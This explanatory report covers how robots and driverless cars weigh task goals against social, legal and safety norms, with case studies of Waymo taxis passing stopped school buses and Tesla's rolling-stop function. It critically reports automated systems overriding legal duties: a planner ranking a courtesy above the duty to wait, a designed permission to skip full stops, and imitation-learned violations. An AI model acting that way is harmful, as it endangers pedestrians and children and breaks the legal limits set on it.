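# How service robots and driverless vehicles follow social and legal norms while doing their tasks

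## What norms a robot must follow, and how they enter its decisions

A service robot is a machine that works for people outside a factory. It may carry meals along a hospital corridor, fetch a drink in someone's home or take groceries down a sidewalk. A driverless vehicle does similar work on public roads, using an automated driving system (the hardware and software that replaces the driver) to steer and brake. Each of these machines has a task goal, such as an address to reach or an object to fetch, but the people around it also expect it to follow social and legal norms. For example, a passenger going to the airport doesn't want the taxi to run a red light on the way, and neither does anyone else on the road.

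A norm is a standard of conduct that others expect an agent to meet. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) gives a narrower definition from psychology, in which an instruction to do or not do something in a given context counts as a norm only if enough members of a community follow it and demand that others follow it too. This demand separates norms from habits. Waiting in line at a coffee shop is a norm because customers demand it of one another, while putting milk in coffee is only a habit, however many people do it. The definition is a little too narrow for vehicles, because it would barely cover a speed limit that most drivers exceed, even though police can still ticket them for speeding.

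### Social norms, legal rules and safety rules

Social norms, such as giving way to a pedestrian on a narrow sidewalk, develop in a community without any one person setting them. People enforce them by frowning, complaining or refusing to have the robot back. These norms vary in strength. In preliminary research, Malle and colleagues found that people largely agree on how to order phrases from "frowned upon" to "forbidden". Social norms also depend on the setting. When the same researchers asked people what one should do in everyday scenes such as a boardroom or a jogging path, 95 percent of the norms they collected applied to only one scene. A designer therefore cannot rely on one short list of social norms for every setting.

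Legislatures and public agencies write legal rules, and officials enforce them. When a driverless car breaks one, the company faces the sanction, which can be heavy. In November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, from the state's freeways after its cars entered active construction zones, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Legal rules range from exact (a limit of 25 miles per hour) to very loose (a duty to drive with reasonable care).

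Safety rules come from engineers, standards bodies and regulators, who usually write them in physical quantities: a minimum gap to a person, a maximum speed or gripping force. The robot's own software enforces most of them from moment to moment. When vehicle software falls short in the United States, the maker files a recall with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026) treats geometric safety limits as fixed constraints for robots with narrow jobs, separate from norms. This separation is convenient for engineering, but bystanders expect a robot to keep its distance just as they expect it to obey the law, and a required gap of one metre can conflict with a legal duty or a courtesy.

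These kinds of norms overlap. Driving on the right, for example, is a convention, a law and a safety measure. Kuipers (2018), in *How Can We Trust a Robot?*, observes that societies enforce some social norms as laws and leave others to informal expectation.

A social or legal norm is an obligation (must), a prohibition (must not) or a permission (may), and it applies only under certain conditions. In *A Computational Framework for Integrating Task Planning and Norm Aware Reasoning*, Krishnamoorthy, Luo and colleagues attach an activation condition and a deactivation condition to each norm, so that the planner considers only the norms in force. The robotics researchers Ribino and Lodato describe a robot on its way to collect a packet at a post office. When it bumps into someone, this activates the norm of apologising, and the robot adds an apology to its plan. Later, it is sitting on a chair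 when an elderly person arrives, and it stands up because a different norm requires it to. A robot also needs to recognise correctly when a norm stops applying. Waymo's taxis sometimes stopped for a school bus but set off again while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

### Two kinds of conflict

Suppose a household robot is told to fetch a pair of reading glasses. The glasses are in the bedroom, and a household rule keeps the robot out of the bedroom at night. This is a task-norm conflict, in which the action that best serves the task breaks a norm. The robot could wait until morning or come back without the glasses, but current planners often do not choose such options. In *NormAct* (2026), a benchmark that measures whether embodied agents follow unspoken social norms, agents reached the goal but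 broke the norm in 779 of the 1,650 trials that gave no hint of the norm, making this the most common outcome.

A conflict between two norms is harder to escape than a conflict between a task and a norm. In *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, Gerdes and Thornton (2016) ask whether a car should cross a double yellow line to avoid a collision. No manoeuvre satisfies both the legal rule against crossing and the safety rule against colliding, and abandoning the trip does not help. If the car is instead stuck behind a double-parked van and nobody is in danger, it can follow every norm by waiting. Only the passenger's schedule suffers, so the conflict is between task and norm.

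A programmer can find some norm conflicts in advance by comparing the rules. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026) distinguishes three kinds, in which the two inconsistent norms may concern the same behaviour, behaviours of which one entails the other, or behaviours that merely overlap. An order to deliver medicine to the bedside and a ban on entering patients' rooms conflict in the second way, because a robot cannot deliver the medicine without entering the room. The rules in the yellow-line case are consistent with each other and become incompatible only because of where another car is at a particular moment, so a designer cannot remove every conflict in advance.

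### Where a norm can fail

A mobile robot repeats a cycle of perceiving, predicting, planning and acting many times a second. Its software turns camera images and laser measurements into a list of objects with positions and speeds, then predicts where the people and vehicles on that list will be a few seconds later. It compares possible paths, picks one, and sends commands to the motors and brakes. A norm can be left out at any of these steps. Humans supply the goals and the planning algorithms, as Kuipers points out, but the robot applies them to its own model of the world.

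A driverless car can enter a closed road because of a fault in perception or in planning. In April and May 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove into freeway construction zones, and seven more entered lanes under construction in the San Francisco area, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says that the cars may have failed to recognise the zones, that their software may have given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The second cause is a planning fault, but an observer at the roadside could not distinguish it from a perception fault.

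A vehicle can also fail to follow a norm because it mispredicts what other drivers will do. In their survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025) note that many prediction models assume that other drivers obey the law. If a car on a side street is about to run its stop sign, a vehicle that predicts it will brake may plan a path that looks safe but is not. One remedy in the survey, by Gressenbuch and Althoff, is a neural network that uses a driver's recent behaviour to predict violations. On highway data, it improved the prediction of events such as illegal lane changes.

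A planner can also choose the wrong response even when it has correct information. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that, on faster roads, a Waymo car that detected a possibly impassable flooded lane might slow down without stopping.

A robot can choose the right action but take it too late. When a power cut darkened San Francisco's traffic signals in December 2025, Waymo's cars had a suitable rule, which was to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 such signals on the Saturday. But they sometimes asked for confirmation before proceeding, the requests piled up, and cars waiting for an answer obstructed the road and added to the congestion. Smart Cities Dive reported that Waymo then announced an update that would take the cars through dark junctions "more decisively".

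Behaviour alone rarely shows which step went wrong. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that a Waymo taxi tried to get around a California Highway Patrol car that was holding back traffic. The software may have failed to recognise what the patrol car was doing, or it may have recognised this but given priority to making progress, and each fault would need a different fix.

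### Three ways to put a norm into a planner

A hard constraint removes every plan that breaks the norm before the planner compares the rest. A penalty keeps such plans available but lowers their scores, so a large enough gain on the task can outweigh the violation. A priority order ranks the norms, which determines which one the robot breaks when it cannot follow them all.

In the penalty method the planner minimises a sum:

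total cost = task cost + (charge for norm 1 × size of violation 1) + (charge for norm 2 × size of violation 2) + …

A robot can record a violation as a yes or no, or measure its size. The driving planner in *Learning to Explain While Planning* (2026) measures speed limit violations as predicted speed minus permitted speed, so a positive number means a violation. It also switches off rules that do not apply at that instant.

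A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of method matters. A hospital cart has to bring supplies to a clinic, and each of its three possible routes breaks a norm. The last two columns apply only to the penalty method, with each penalty given in minutes.

| Route | Travel time | Norm broken | Charge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical corridor | 4 min | Keep the way to the operating rooms clear (safety rule) | 4 min | 8 min |
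| Through the ward | 6 min | Leave patients in peace during rest hour (social norm) | 3 min | 9 min |
| Visitors' elevator | 9 min | Let waiting visitors board first (social norm) | 1 min | 10 min |

With penalties, the cart takes the surgical corridor, which has the lowest total.

If the engineer makes all three norms hard constraints, no route is allowed and the cart stays where it is. If she instead makes only the safety rule a hard constraint and leaves the two courtesies out of the planner, the corridor is ruled out and the cart takes the faster of the other two routes, through the ward.

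If the safety rule ranks first, the patients' rest second and the elevator courtesy last, the cart breaks the elevator courtesy and takes the elevator. It arrives five minutes later than it would have by the corridor.

The penalties in the table follow the same ranking as the priority order, but the penalty method still sends the cart down the corridor that the hospital most wants clear. This is because the corridor saves two minutes, and its penalty is only one minute more than the ward's. If the corridor's penalty were six minutes instead of four, the cart would go through the ward. The route therefore depends on the sizes of the penalties, and there is no obvious way to set them.

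Gerdes and Thornton warn against setting enormous penalties for breaking important norms, because when one penalty is orders of magnitude larger than the others, the optimisation can become badly conditioned and produce abrupt or extreme commands. They prefer to rule out collisions with a hard constraint. But hard constraints can also cause problems, as they show in a simulation of a car that meets an obstacle in its lane. With hard constraints on both lane boundaries, the car brakes to a stop and stays there, blocking the road along with the obstacle for everyone behind. The car goes round the obstacle when there is no oncoming traffic if crossing the centre line in a passing zone carries only a low penalty and collisions are still ruled out.

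To handle situations with no lawful plan, they use a "soft constraint". It works as a hard constraint as long as some plan satisfies it, and becomes a very high cost when none does. Giving more important constraints higher costs ranks them. Working planners can therefore mix all three methods, and what matters is which method they use for each norm.

### Vague words and uncertain facts

All of this assumes that the planner can tell whether a plan breaks a norm, which legal language often makes difficult. Words such as "reasonable" or "impede" have no exact boundaries, so applying them takes judgement. Legal philosophers call this open texture. Software still needs a threshold. Manas and colleagues ask "how safe is safe?" when discussing the duty to keep a safe distance. Their survey describes a proposal by Yu and colleagues to derive the threshold from human driving data, for instance by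 analysing hundreds of lane changes to find how much sideways movement typically interferes with another car. McLachlan and colleagues allow a 5 percent tolerance on speed limits to match actual enforcement. Manas and colleagues liken the use of driving statistics to the way courts assess reasonableness. I think the comparison is only partly right for any such threshold, because the data show what drivers usually do, and a judge may decide that the usual practice was careless.

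Even when a rule's wording is clear, a robot can have difficulty grounding it, which means deciding from sensor data whether the rule's predicates are true. Predicates are true-or-false statements about the situation, such as "an officer has ordered this car to stop". One of Waymo's November 2026 recalls followed a collision at an intersection under manual traffic control. The car had followed an officer's directions, and then something temporarily hid the officer from view, The Straits Times reported. An order to stop still applies when the officer is out of sight, so grounding requires memory as well as good cameras. Malle and colleagues suggest making grounding easier by confining a robot to a place with few contexts, such as a nursing home, and equipping it with reliable signs of each context, but a taxi in city traffic can't be confined this way.

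The ten cases below cover different aspects of these difficulties. Waymo's taxis at school buses, Tesla's cars at stop signs and delivery robots on sidewalks come first because they operate in public, where failures leave a record. The next five are research systems that each approach planning differently: with penalties, logical formulas, a ranking of rules, rules with exceptions, or a check on a robot arm's plan before the arm moves. All five need someone to supply the norms. The last two cases are attempts to find out what those norms are, one by asking people and the other by using language models.

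## Waymo's driverless taxis and stopped school buses

In Texas, a driver approaching a school bus that has stopped and is showing its stop signals must stop and remain stopped. The signals are flashing red lights and a stop arm, which is a stop sign that swings out from the driver's side of the bus. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, cites section 545.066 of the state's Transportation Code for this rule. CBS News reported in *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* that all 50 states have such a law.

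By mid-January 2026, Austin's school district had counted 24 illegal passes of stopped school buses by Waymo's taxis, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Atlanta's schools had counted nine since May 2025, Blad (2026) reported in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*. This should be one of the easier traffic laws to program, because the obligation to stop begins when the bus's signals come on and ends when they go off, and the rule has no word like "reasonable" that is open to interpretation.

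### How a stopped car came to drive on

Waymo explained one cause in recall report 25E084, filed with NHTSA on 10 December 2025. Besides stopping for school buses, the taxis had features that kept them from holding up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. This courtesy is sensible because a bus full of children shouldn't have to wait for a taxi that is blocking a narrow street.

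These features caused no known trouble at school buses until Waymo changed a different part of the software. Its release of 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, used a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. After that, some encounters went wrong in the following way:

1. The taxi came up to a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, and it stopped or began to stop.
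2. While it yielded, the software calculated that the taxi might be impeding the school bus or another priority vehicle.
3. The planner put clearing the way above staying put.
4. The taxi drove on while the bus was still showing its signals.

Two errors together caused this behaviour. The software wrongly predicted that the taxi was in the way, and the planner put the courtesy of making room ahead of the legal duty to wait. The wrong ranking had probably been in the software before August, but it did no visible harm while the software rarely predicted an obstruction at a stopped school bus, so a test of the older version might well have missed it. Changing the prediction method was enough to make the cars start breaking the law, without any change to the norms in the software.

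The two norms seldom conflict at a school bus. A bus with its stop arm out will stay where it is, so a car waiting for it is not holding it up. The stop arm triggers the duty to stop and is also good evidence of what the bus will do next, and human drivers use both facts without thinking about it.

Waymo's remedy changed the order of the car's priorities. With the new software, the car "does not prioritize moving to avoid impeding vehicles" over remaining stationary for a bus with active signals. The recall report also mentions other enhancements around school buses, but it does not say that Waymo corrected the prediction. Under the new order, a wrong prediction of this kind no longer matters. The drawback is that the car would also stay stopped when the conflict is real, for example when an ambulance comes up behind a taxi that is waiting for a bus. The formal methods for ranking traffic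 rules described later in this report try to deal with such cases.

The first known case occurred on 22 September 2025, when a taxi slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then passed it before the stop arm had retracted. Waymo found the case through its own monitoring, and the police issued no citation. In October its engineers investigated a rise in such passes and identified the behaviour. On 30 October the company's Field Safety Committee decided to send out a hotfix, an urgent correction outside the normal release schedule, and it reached all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November.

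On 24 November the head of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo whether it had a fix and whether it planned to file a recall, in an email the agency published as Topka (2025), *School Bus Follow Up Austin*. Waymo's Safety Board decided on a formal recall on 2 December, after reviewing, among other things, how often human drivers improperly pass school buses. The recall covered 3,067 driving systems. Waymo owned all the cars and had already updated them, so nobody had to bring one in. The company linked the fault to 12 citations, all from 25 September to 14 November, and to no collisions.

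### Violations that the fault does not explain

Waymo's cars evidently also passed school buses illegally for reasons other than the fault. By 20 November, Austin's school district had documented 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, so at least seven were not among the 12 citations that Waymo attributed to the fault. Atlanta's count began in May, three months before the faulty release.

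On 22 September 2025, a Waymo taxi in Atlanta came out of a side street towards the right side of a stopped school bus, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). It stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, and continued down the road past the stop arm on the other side. Waymo told ConsumerAffairs (*How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*) that the car had approached from an angle where the flashing lights and stop sign were not visible. If so, this was mainly a failure of perception, and no ranking of norms would have prevented it. But the bus had also swung out a crossing control arm, a bar at the front that keeps children from walking close to the bumper, and students were getting off on the side the taxi came from. A rule that checks only whether the stop arm is out would use neither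 of these clues.

Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so NHTSA judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened.

In Austin, Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's school transport, told School Transportation News that the taxis treated a school bus like a stop sign and that some did not stop at all. Stopping and then driving on, as at a stop sign, fits the fault in the recall report better than not stopping does.

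Waymo told the district on 5 November that its updates were in place. Five more violations had occurred by 20 November, though some may have involved cars without the hotfix, which did not reach every car until 17 November. The district then demanded that Waymo keep its taxis off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. A district spokesperson told CBS News that Waymo refused.

In early December the Austin school district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour test with two of its cars. Waymo said it was collecting data on "various light patterns and conditions", which suggests that its engineers suspected a problem with how the cars recognised the signals, as well as with how they ranked the norms. Waymo cars illegally passed school buses again on 11, 13 and 19 December and on 12 January, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin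 ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. Video from 19 December appears to show a taxi slowing but not stopping as an adult and a child cross in front of it, The Independent reported in *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin*.

A rough count suggests that the update helped. Austin recorded 19 violations in about three months up to 20 November, or about three every two weeks, and five in the following eight weeks. However, those eight weeks included the winter holidays, when school buses don't run. The district had asked for a guarantee that the cars would obey the law, and they were still breaking it, though less often.

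### A wrong answer from remote assistance

The violation of 12 January 2026 had a different cause, and the NTSB has described it in detail. At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo taxi was coming the other way. The taxi was required to stop because the road has two through-lanes in each direction and no divider. It was the first vehicle to stop.

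The taxi then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, staff who answer the car's questions but do not steer it. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the taxi drove on past the bus while the stop arms were still out. No crash occurred. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and its account does not explain why the agent gave that answer.

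The change in the order of norms could not help here, because a duty to wait for a school bus with active signals has no effect once the software has registered that there is no such bus. The car's first move was right, but it then relied on a human agent to judge whether the vehicle was a school bus with active signals, and the agent got it wrong. The wording of the question may also have contributed to the error. It asked both whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on, so a "No" didn't indicate which of the two the agent was denying.

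The two possible mistakes also have very different consequences. If an agent wrongly answers "Yes", the taxi waits until someone corrects the answer or the bus leaves, but if the agent wrongly answers "No", the taxi drives past children. A designer could therefore require more evidence for moving than for waiting, such as a second agent's opinion or a check that the car's own cameras no longer detect flashing lights. Extra confirmation takes time, as it did during San Francisco's power cut, but the delay is limited because a school bus soon leaves its stop.

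In a letter of 3 December, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA had already asked Waymo what role remote assistance played around stopped school buses and what criteria the software or a remote agent used to decide that a car could proceed. Two days after the East Oltorf Street case, the Austin district reported that another Waymo car had passed a stopped bus, this one on a special-needs route.

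### The recall query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency will assess whether the 2025 remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo reported the fix complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on the agency's filing, adds that NHTSA wrote of "a large number of reported incidents" but kept the total confidential. The filing lists eight citations from the Austin district, far fewer than the district's own count, and the blog found no explanation for the difference.

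The faulty release was on the road for about two months before the hotfix was complete, while almost a year passed between the hotfix and the query. Even a much lower rate of incidents could produce a majority after the fix, so that majority doesn't mean the cars got worse. NHTSA's statement does show that the problem continued after the fix. In Austin's figures up to January, however, most violations came before the fix, so many of the agency's later incidents must have happened after January, in other places, or without drawing a citation.

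NHTSA has not decided whether the remedy failed. The later incidents could come from a form of the original fault that the hotfix missed. They could also come from signals that the cars did not detect or from wrong answers by remote staff, in which case the hotfix may have worked as intended but not been enough. Each cause would need a different repair.

Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026. It also welcomed further discussion of how recall procedures should apply to driving software that changes over time, according to EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*. The claim about citations deserves some weight because Austin has cameras on all 519 of its buses. They caught 24 violations in about five months, so a long period with none would suggest improvement. But this is Waymo's own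 statement, it covers a summer holiday, and incidents don't always lead to citations. The first known case of the fault drew none.

### Is the fleet worse than human drivers?

Human drivers also pass stopped school buses. Austin's school district saw 10,000 to 12,000 violations a year before cameras were installed in 2024, and now sees a little over 7,000. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told KSAT that the November update had brought the cars "to a level better than human drivers" in this respect (*Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025).

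Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the school district's police, told FOX 7 Austin that his department had issued more than 7,000 violations to vehicles of all kinds, and he conceded that Waymo's 24 seemed few by comparison. But he said that about 98 percent of the people who received a violation in the first semester did not receive a second one, while Waymo kept receiving them.

In this argument, the fleet counts as one driver, which is right in an important way because taxis on the same release run the same software. A mistake one car makes at a certain kind of bus stop is therefore likely to recur when another car meets the same conditions. The district mails each citation to the vehicle's registered owner, which is always Waymo. The question of whom to ticket when nobody is driving comes up again with Tesla.

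But the 98 percent figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because one person meets far fewer school buses than a fleet does. If a driver passes one in every thousand stopped buses, at random, and meets 20 more in the semester after her first ticket, her chance of a second ticket is 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2 percent. So 98 percent of such drivers would not repeat the offence even if the ticket had no effect on their driving. A fleet with the same failure rate that met 2,000 stopped buses a week would commit about two violations every week.

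The single-driver argument is stronger when applied to correcting mistakes. Waymo can change the behaviour of some 3,000 cars within two weeks, whereas a ticket can change the habits of only one motorist, so it is fair to expect a known mistake to nearly disappear from the whole fleet once the correction is in. By that standard, the violations in Austin in December and January count against Waymo, although they may have come from several different mistakes.

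In Pickford's totals, Waymo's 24 violations are about one in 290 of the 7,000. Its taxis did better than the average vehicle only if they made up more than one in 290 of the vehicles that met a stopped bus in Austin. However, the two totals may not cover the same months, and they don't show how many Waymo taxis or other vehicles met a stopped bus.

A fair comparison needs that missing number, which statisticians call exposure. NHTSA asked Waymo for part of it in December 2025, requesting the number of times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. Peña has spoken of thousands of school bus encounters a week, but encounters with moving buses don't show whether a car stops when it should. The count should include only encounters in which the bus is showing its stop signals and the law requires the vehicle to stop. It should probably also exclude cars stuck behind another stopped car,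 because their drivers have no chance to break the rule.

The same count is needed for human drivers, but Austin's camera system isn't set up to provide it. The cameras send footage for review when they register a possible violation, so motorists who wait properly aren't counted. Someone would have to review complete recordings from the same routes and hours and count all the vehicles that stopped and all those that passed. They would also have to separate Waymo's encounters by software release to avoid mixing results from before and after the hotfix.

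The scene on East Oltorf Street is a tiny comparison of this kind, since all the vehicles there met the same bus. Six vehicles passed it, five of them with human drivers, and four of those five went by while the taxi was standing still. That makes the taxi look rather good, but the NTSB described this scene because a Waymo taxi broke the law in it. Other scenes, in which a taxi broke the law alone or waited while others drove past, could make the taxis look worse or better.

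The danger of each violation also matters. Waymo pointed out in the recall report that the sensors and software that detect pedestrians kept working while its cars drove past buses. The company also often cites its general record, including 92 percent fewer crashes with pedestrian injuries than human drivers. Two outside analyses support its claim to be safer overall, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). This is a valid argument about injuries, since a driver who passes a bus while looking at his phone is more dangerous than a car that is tracking every child. But the law also lets children cross on the assumption that traffic will wait, so the risk of injury isn't the only consideration. The district's lawyer wrote that in one Austin case, a taxi drove past just after a student had crossed in front of it and while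 the student was still in the road.

### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo taxi struck a nine-year-old girl near her elementary school in Santa Monica, California. No school bus seems to have been involved. The taxi had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school at about 8:30 a.m. and turned left into 24th Street, where five vehicles were queued in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last vehicle and ran across the road, passing between it and a large SUV ahead, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The taxi braked but hit her with its front right side. She got up and walked to the curb with minor injuries.

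The taxi had been travelling at 17 mph where the limit was 25 mph, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone.

Waymo argues that the software did better than a person would have. The company said the taxi detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to its model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. The claim is plausible for reaction time, since a computer can brake sooner than a person. But the taxi's speed helped create that situation, and a careful parent who knew the street at drop-off time might have been driving more slowly.

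By Waymo's figures, the car slowed from 17 to 6 mph before it hit the girl. Under the same steady braking over the same distance, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount, whatever its starting speed. Here it fell by 17² − 6² = 253. For a car starting at 15 mph, the square is only 15² = 225, so with the same braking from the same point it would have stopped before reaching her. The figures are approximate, and a slower car would have arrived a moment later, when the girl was somewhere else, but driving about 2 mph slower may have been enough to avoid the collision.

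NHTSA opened an investigation, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), into whether the taxi "exercised appropriate caution" given the nearby school, the hour and the young pedestrians. "Appropriate" is open-textured, meaning that its definition doesn't settle every case, but many of the facts that call for caution are fairly easy to detect. A map shows the school, a clock gives the hour, and cameras can pick out a crossing guard, a line of waiting cars and children on the sidewalk. It is harder to decide how much the taxi should slow down for each of these.

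Driving at 10 mph instead of 17 for 500 feet near a school adds about 14 seconds to a trip, which few passengers would mind on a school morning. But children also run out between parked cars on streets with no school, and a taxi that drove at 10 mph past every row of parked cars would soon frustrate the drivers held up behind it.

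## Tesla's rolling stops and the choice between custom and the letter of the law

Tesla's engineers deliberately wrote a traffic violation into their software, whereas Waymo never intended its taxis to pass stopped school buses. In October 2020 Tesla gave a limited group of customers a test version of Full Self-Driving (FSD), its driver-assistance software, with a function called "rolling stop". At all-way stops, where every approach has a stop sign, the car could roll slowly past the sign without stopping, as many people do when nobody is around. Most US states require a full stop, as The Drive noted when Tesla recalled the software.

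FSD steers and brakes, but someone in the driver's seat must watch the road and be ready to take over.

### Seven conditions for breaking a rule

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists the conditions for a rolling stop, all of which had to hold:

1. The driver's FSD settings allowed rolling stops.
2. The car was approaching an all-way stop.
3. It was travelling below 5.6 mph (9 km/h).
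4. The software detected no relevant moving cars near the intersection.
5. It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there either.
6. The car had sufficient visibility on its approach.
7. Every road into the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition failed, the car came to a full stop. In effect, Tesla had written a permission with seven activation conditions that took priority over a legal obligation. The driver controlled the first condition by choosing a driving style. InsideEVs reported that two of the three styles Tesla offered in 2021, Average and Assertive, allowed rolling stops.

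Tesla discussed the function with NHTSA on 10 and 19 January 2022 and decided on a recall on 20 January. The recall covered 53,822 cars, and a software update switched the function off. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the function. Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, wrote that "there were no safety issues", since the car slowed to about 2 mph and continued only if the view was clear. NHTSA replied that federal law prohibits the sale of vehicles with defects, according to Insurance Journal (2022). The software did what its designers wanted, although the word "defect" usually suggests a malfunction, and the recall report lists the design itself as the cause.

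Incomplete stops continued after Tesla switched off the function. In February 2023, Tesla recalled all 362,758 cars with the test version of FSD, partly because they did not always come to a complete stop or follow speed limits, Fortune (2023) reported.

### Is it better to drive like everyone else?

People on the road predict one another partly from habit, so a car that follows local custom is easier to predict. A driver who expects the car ahead to roll through a stop sign may brake late if it stops completely. Following custom also avoids holding up other drivers. On a freeway where traffic flows at 70 mph and the limit is 55, a car that keeps to 55 makes everyone behind it slow down or change lanes.

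This is a reasonable argument for keeping up with traffic on a freeway, but it hardly applies to Tesla's rolling stops. The function worked only when the software detected no relevant moving cars, cyclists or pedestrians nearby, so there was almost nobody to surprise or delay, except perhaps a driver behind. Rolling also saved very little time. If the car brakes and accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, going from 5.6 mph (2.5 metres per second) to zero and back takes 2.5 seconds and covers about 3.1 metres. At a steady 5.6 mph, the car would cover the same distance in 1.25 seconds, so rolling saves about 1.25 seconds, plus any time the car would have spent standing still.

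The main objection is that the company chose the violation in advance, for every car. A person who rolls through a stop sign makes that choice at one corner, while looking at it, and risks a ticket, whereas Tesla made it for thousands of corners that its engineers had never seen. When the engineers set the conditions for a rolling stop, they could easily have missed a hazard at some of those corners, such as a hedge tall enough to hide a child.

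A full stop also guards against perception errors. If the software fails to detect a cyclist, condition 5 appears to hold and the car rolls through, so the exception is most dangerous when the sensors are wrong. A full stop would give the cameras another moment to find the cyclist and show the cyclist clearly that the car is waiting. Under condition 2, mistaking a two-way stop for an all-way stop would be a worse error, because the cross traffic has no stop sign and may arrive fast.

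Musk's claim that the function was safe is still plausible for most corners, because a car moving at 2 mph can stop almost at once. But Tesla's clean record is weak support for the claim, since the recall report does not give the number of rolling stops the cars made. Even if the practice is safe, that doesn't mean a carmaker should be the one to allow it. A legislature that relaxed the rule would have to do so publicly, so pedestrians would know what to expect.

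### Violations that nobody specified

Engineers had written the rolling stop as a rule, so Tesla could list its conditions and switch it off. Software that learns to drive from examples can learn to make rolling stops without one. Tesla calls its current software an "end-to-end driving network", according to Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026). An end-to-end network is a neural network that turns camera images into driving decisions without hand-written rules.

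Developers often train such networks by imitation. They record camera images and a human driver's actions, then have the network predict the actions from the images. Over a huge number of recordings, they adjust the network slightly after each prediction to reduce the error. The error is small when the network's predictions match what the drivers did, whether or not they obeyed the law.

Suppose the recordings include 100 drivers at empty all-way stops, of whom 20 stop fully and 80 slow to 4 mph. If the training minimises the average squared error in the predicted lowest speed, the best prediction is the mean:

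0.2 × 0 mph + 0.8 × 4 mph = 3.2 mph

The trained car would never stop fully at such a corner, although a fifth of the drivers did. A network that reproduces the most common behaviour would roll through at 4 mph, and one that picks among the recorded behaviours in proportion to how often they occur would roll through four times out of five. All three versions of the car break the law, even though no engineer told them to.

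The network may also learn when people tend to roll through stop signs, for example late at night or when no police car is in sight. NHTSA could find Tesla's seven conditions in a report, but nobody can read learned conditions like these directly from a neural network's millions of numerical settings.

Developers could train the network only on drivers who stopped fully, but in this example that would discard 80 percent of the recordings, and the remaining 20 drivers may be unusual. If most of them stopped because someone was about to cross, the network could learn to stop only when a pedestrian is present. Developers can instead penalise violations during training, or check each plan against a rule before the car carries it out. Both methods require a precise definition of a violation, which efforts to translate traffic statutes into logical formulas aim to provide.

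Human habits influence some of the car's decisions. According to Tesla's owner's manual, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, the software sets its speed using posted limits, navigation data, the speed of surrounding traffic and historical data from other Teslas. If other Teslas usually went 33 mph on a street with a 25 mph limit, the historical data would favour speeding there. Version 15 of FSD, which Tesla began releasing in November 2026, also learns the start and end of a route from the fleet's preferences and chooses parking places based partly on the owner's parking history. An owner who often parks in a fire lane could conceivably teach the car to do the same.

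### From Sloth to Mad Max

Tesla now offers five driving styles, called Sloth, Chill, Standard, Hurry and Mad Max. According to the manual, only Sloth, the default, keeps the car under the speed limit. Standard matches the flow of traffic, Hurry is faster, and Mad Max is faster still and changes lanes more often. Tesla's release notes, reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2026.4.5*, say that more assertive styles have higher maximum speeds. They also say that the scroll wheel on the steering wheel, which drivers previously used to set exactly how far the car could exceed the limit, now changes the style. Tesla's software now works out the speed from the chosen style.

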